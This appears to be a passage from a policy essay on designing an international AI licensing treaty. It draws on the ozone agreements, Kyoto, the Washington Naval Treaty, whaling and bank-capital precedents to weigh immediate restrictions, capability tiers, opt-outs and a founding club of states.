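*50 × 2 + 50 × 4 = 300*

The ozone agreements are the strongest evidence for starting with weak terms and tightening them later. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required research and cooperation but no cuts in emissions. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999, and three years later they changed this to a complete phase-out. The protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. The climate convention of 1992 followed the same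 approach with a worse result. Its Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did not come into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

Even the thirty months between Vienna and Montreal would be a long time in AI. Finke therefore reverses the order, so that restrictions apply from the first day and the parties postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. A licensing framework could likewise start with duties that need no further research, such as incident reports and a default ban on large unlicensed training runs, and leave evaluations to a protocol with a fixed date for its first draft. But the ban would make the framework harder to sign, and the leader might then stay out of both the framework and the protocol.

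Tiers by capability, with the heaviest duties on states that host frontier developers, would spare most governments much of the burden. Judging by what Bernauer and colleagues found, assistance to poorer states should attract more of them. But tiers by capability differ from the arrangement in Gilligan's argument, where reluctant states take on less, because they would put the heaviest duties on the state willing to accept the least. In the model, the 50 per cent state would be in the top tier and would not join.

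Tiers that name countries can also cause resentment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. An AI treaty should define the tier by a fact, such as a state's first training run above the line, so that any state can enter or leave it.

The third design lets a state opt out of particular terms by notice, as aviation does with notified differences. Whaling shows the risk. Norway objected when the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, and it resumed commercial hunting in 1993. States that object tend to be those whose industry the rule is meant to restrain. An opt-out is therefore safer if it leaves the state bound by a written fallback rather than by no rule at all. For example, a state that opted out of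 barring release before an evaluator has reported could still have to send the other parties a copy of the report. Each opt-out should also expire after a year or two unless the state renews it and gives its reasons in public.

In 1998, Downs and colleagues favoured a small founding group as the remedy, and the Basel Committee shows that a club can set standards that outsiders later copy. The Norwegian and Finnish call indicates which states are most willing to found an AI club, but neither the United States nor China has signed it. On Epoch AI's estimates, a group that included neither country could cover at most about a tenth of the computing in large clusters.

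Such a group would have to rely on access to its customers. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan are markets that American developers want, and together they could require a licence on common terms before developers sell a model to their citizens. Britain and the United States put similar pressure on other governments over bank capital in 1987. The licence would not cover models that developers keep for their own research. The group's leverage would also weaken as members came to depend on American models, so a founding group should agree on its terms early.
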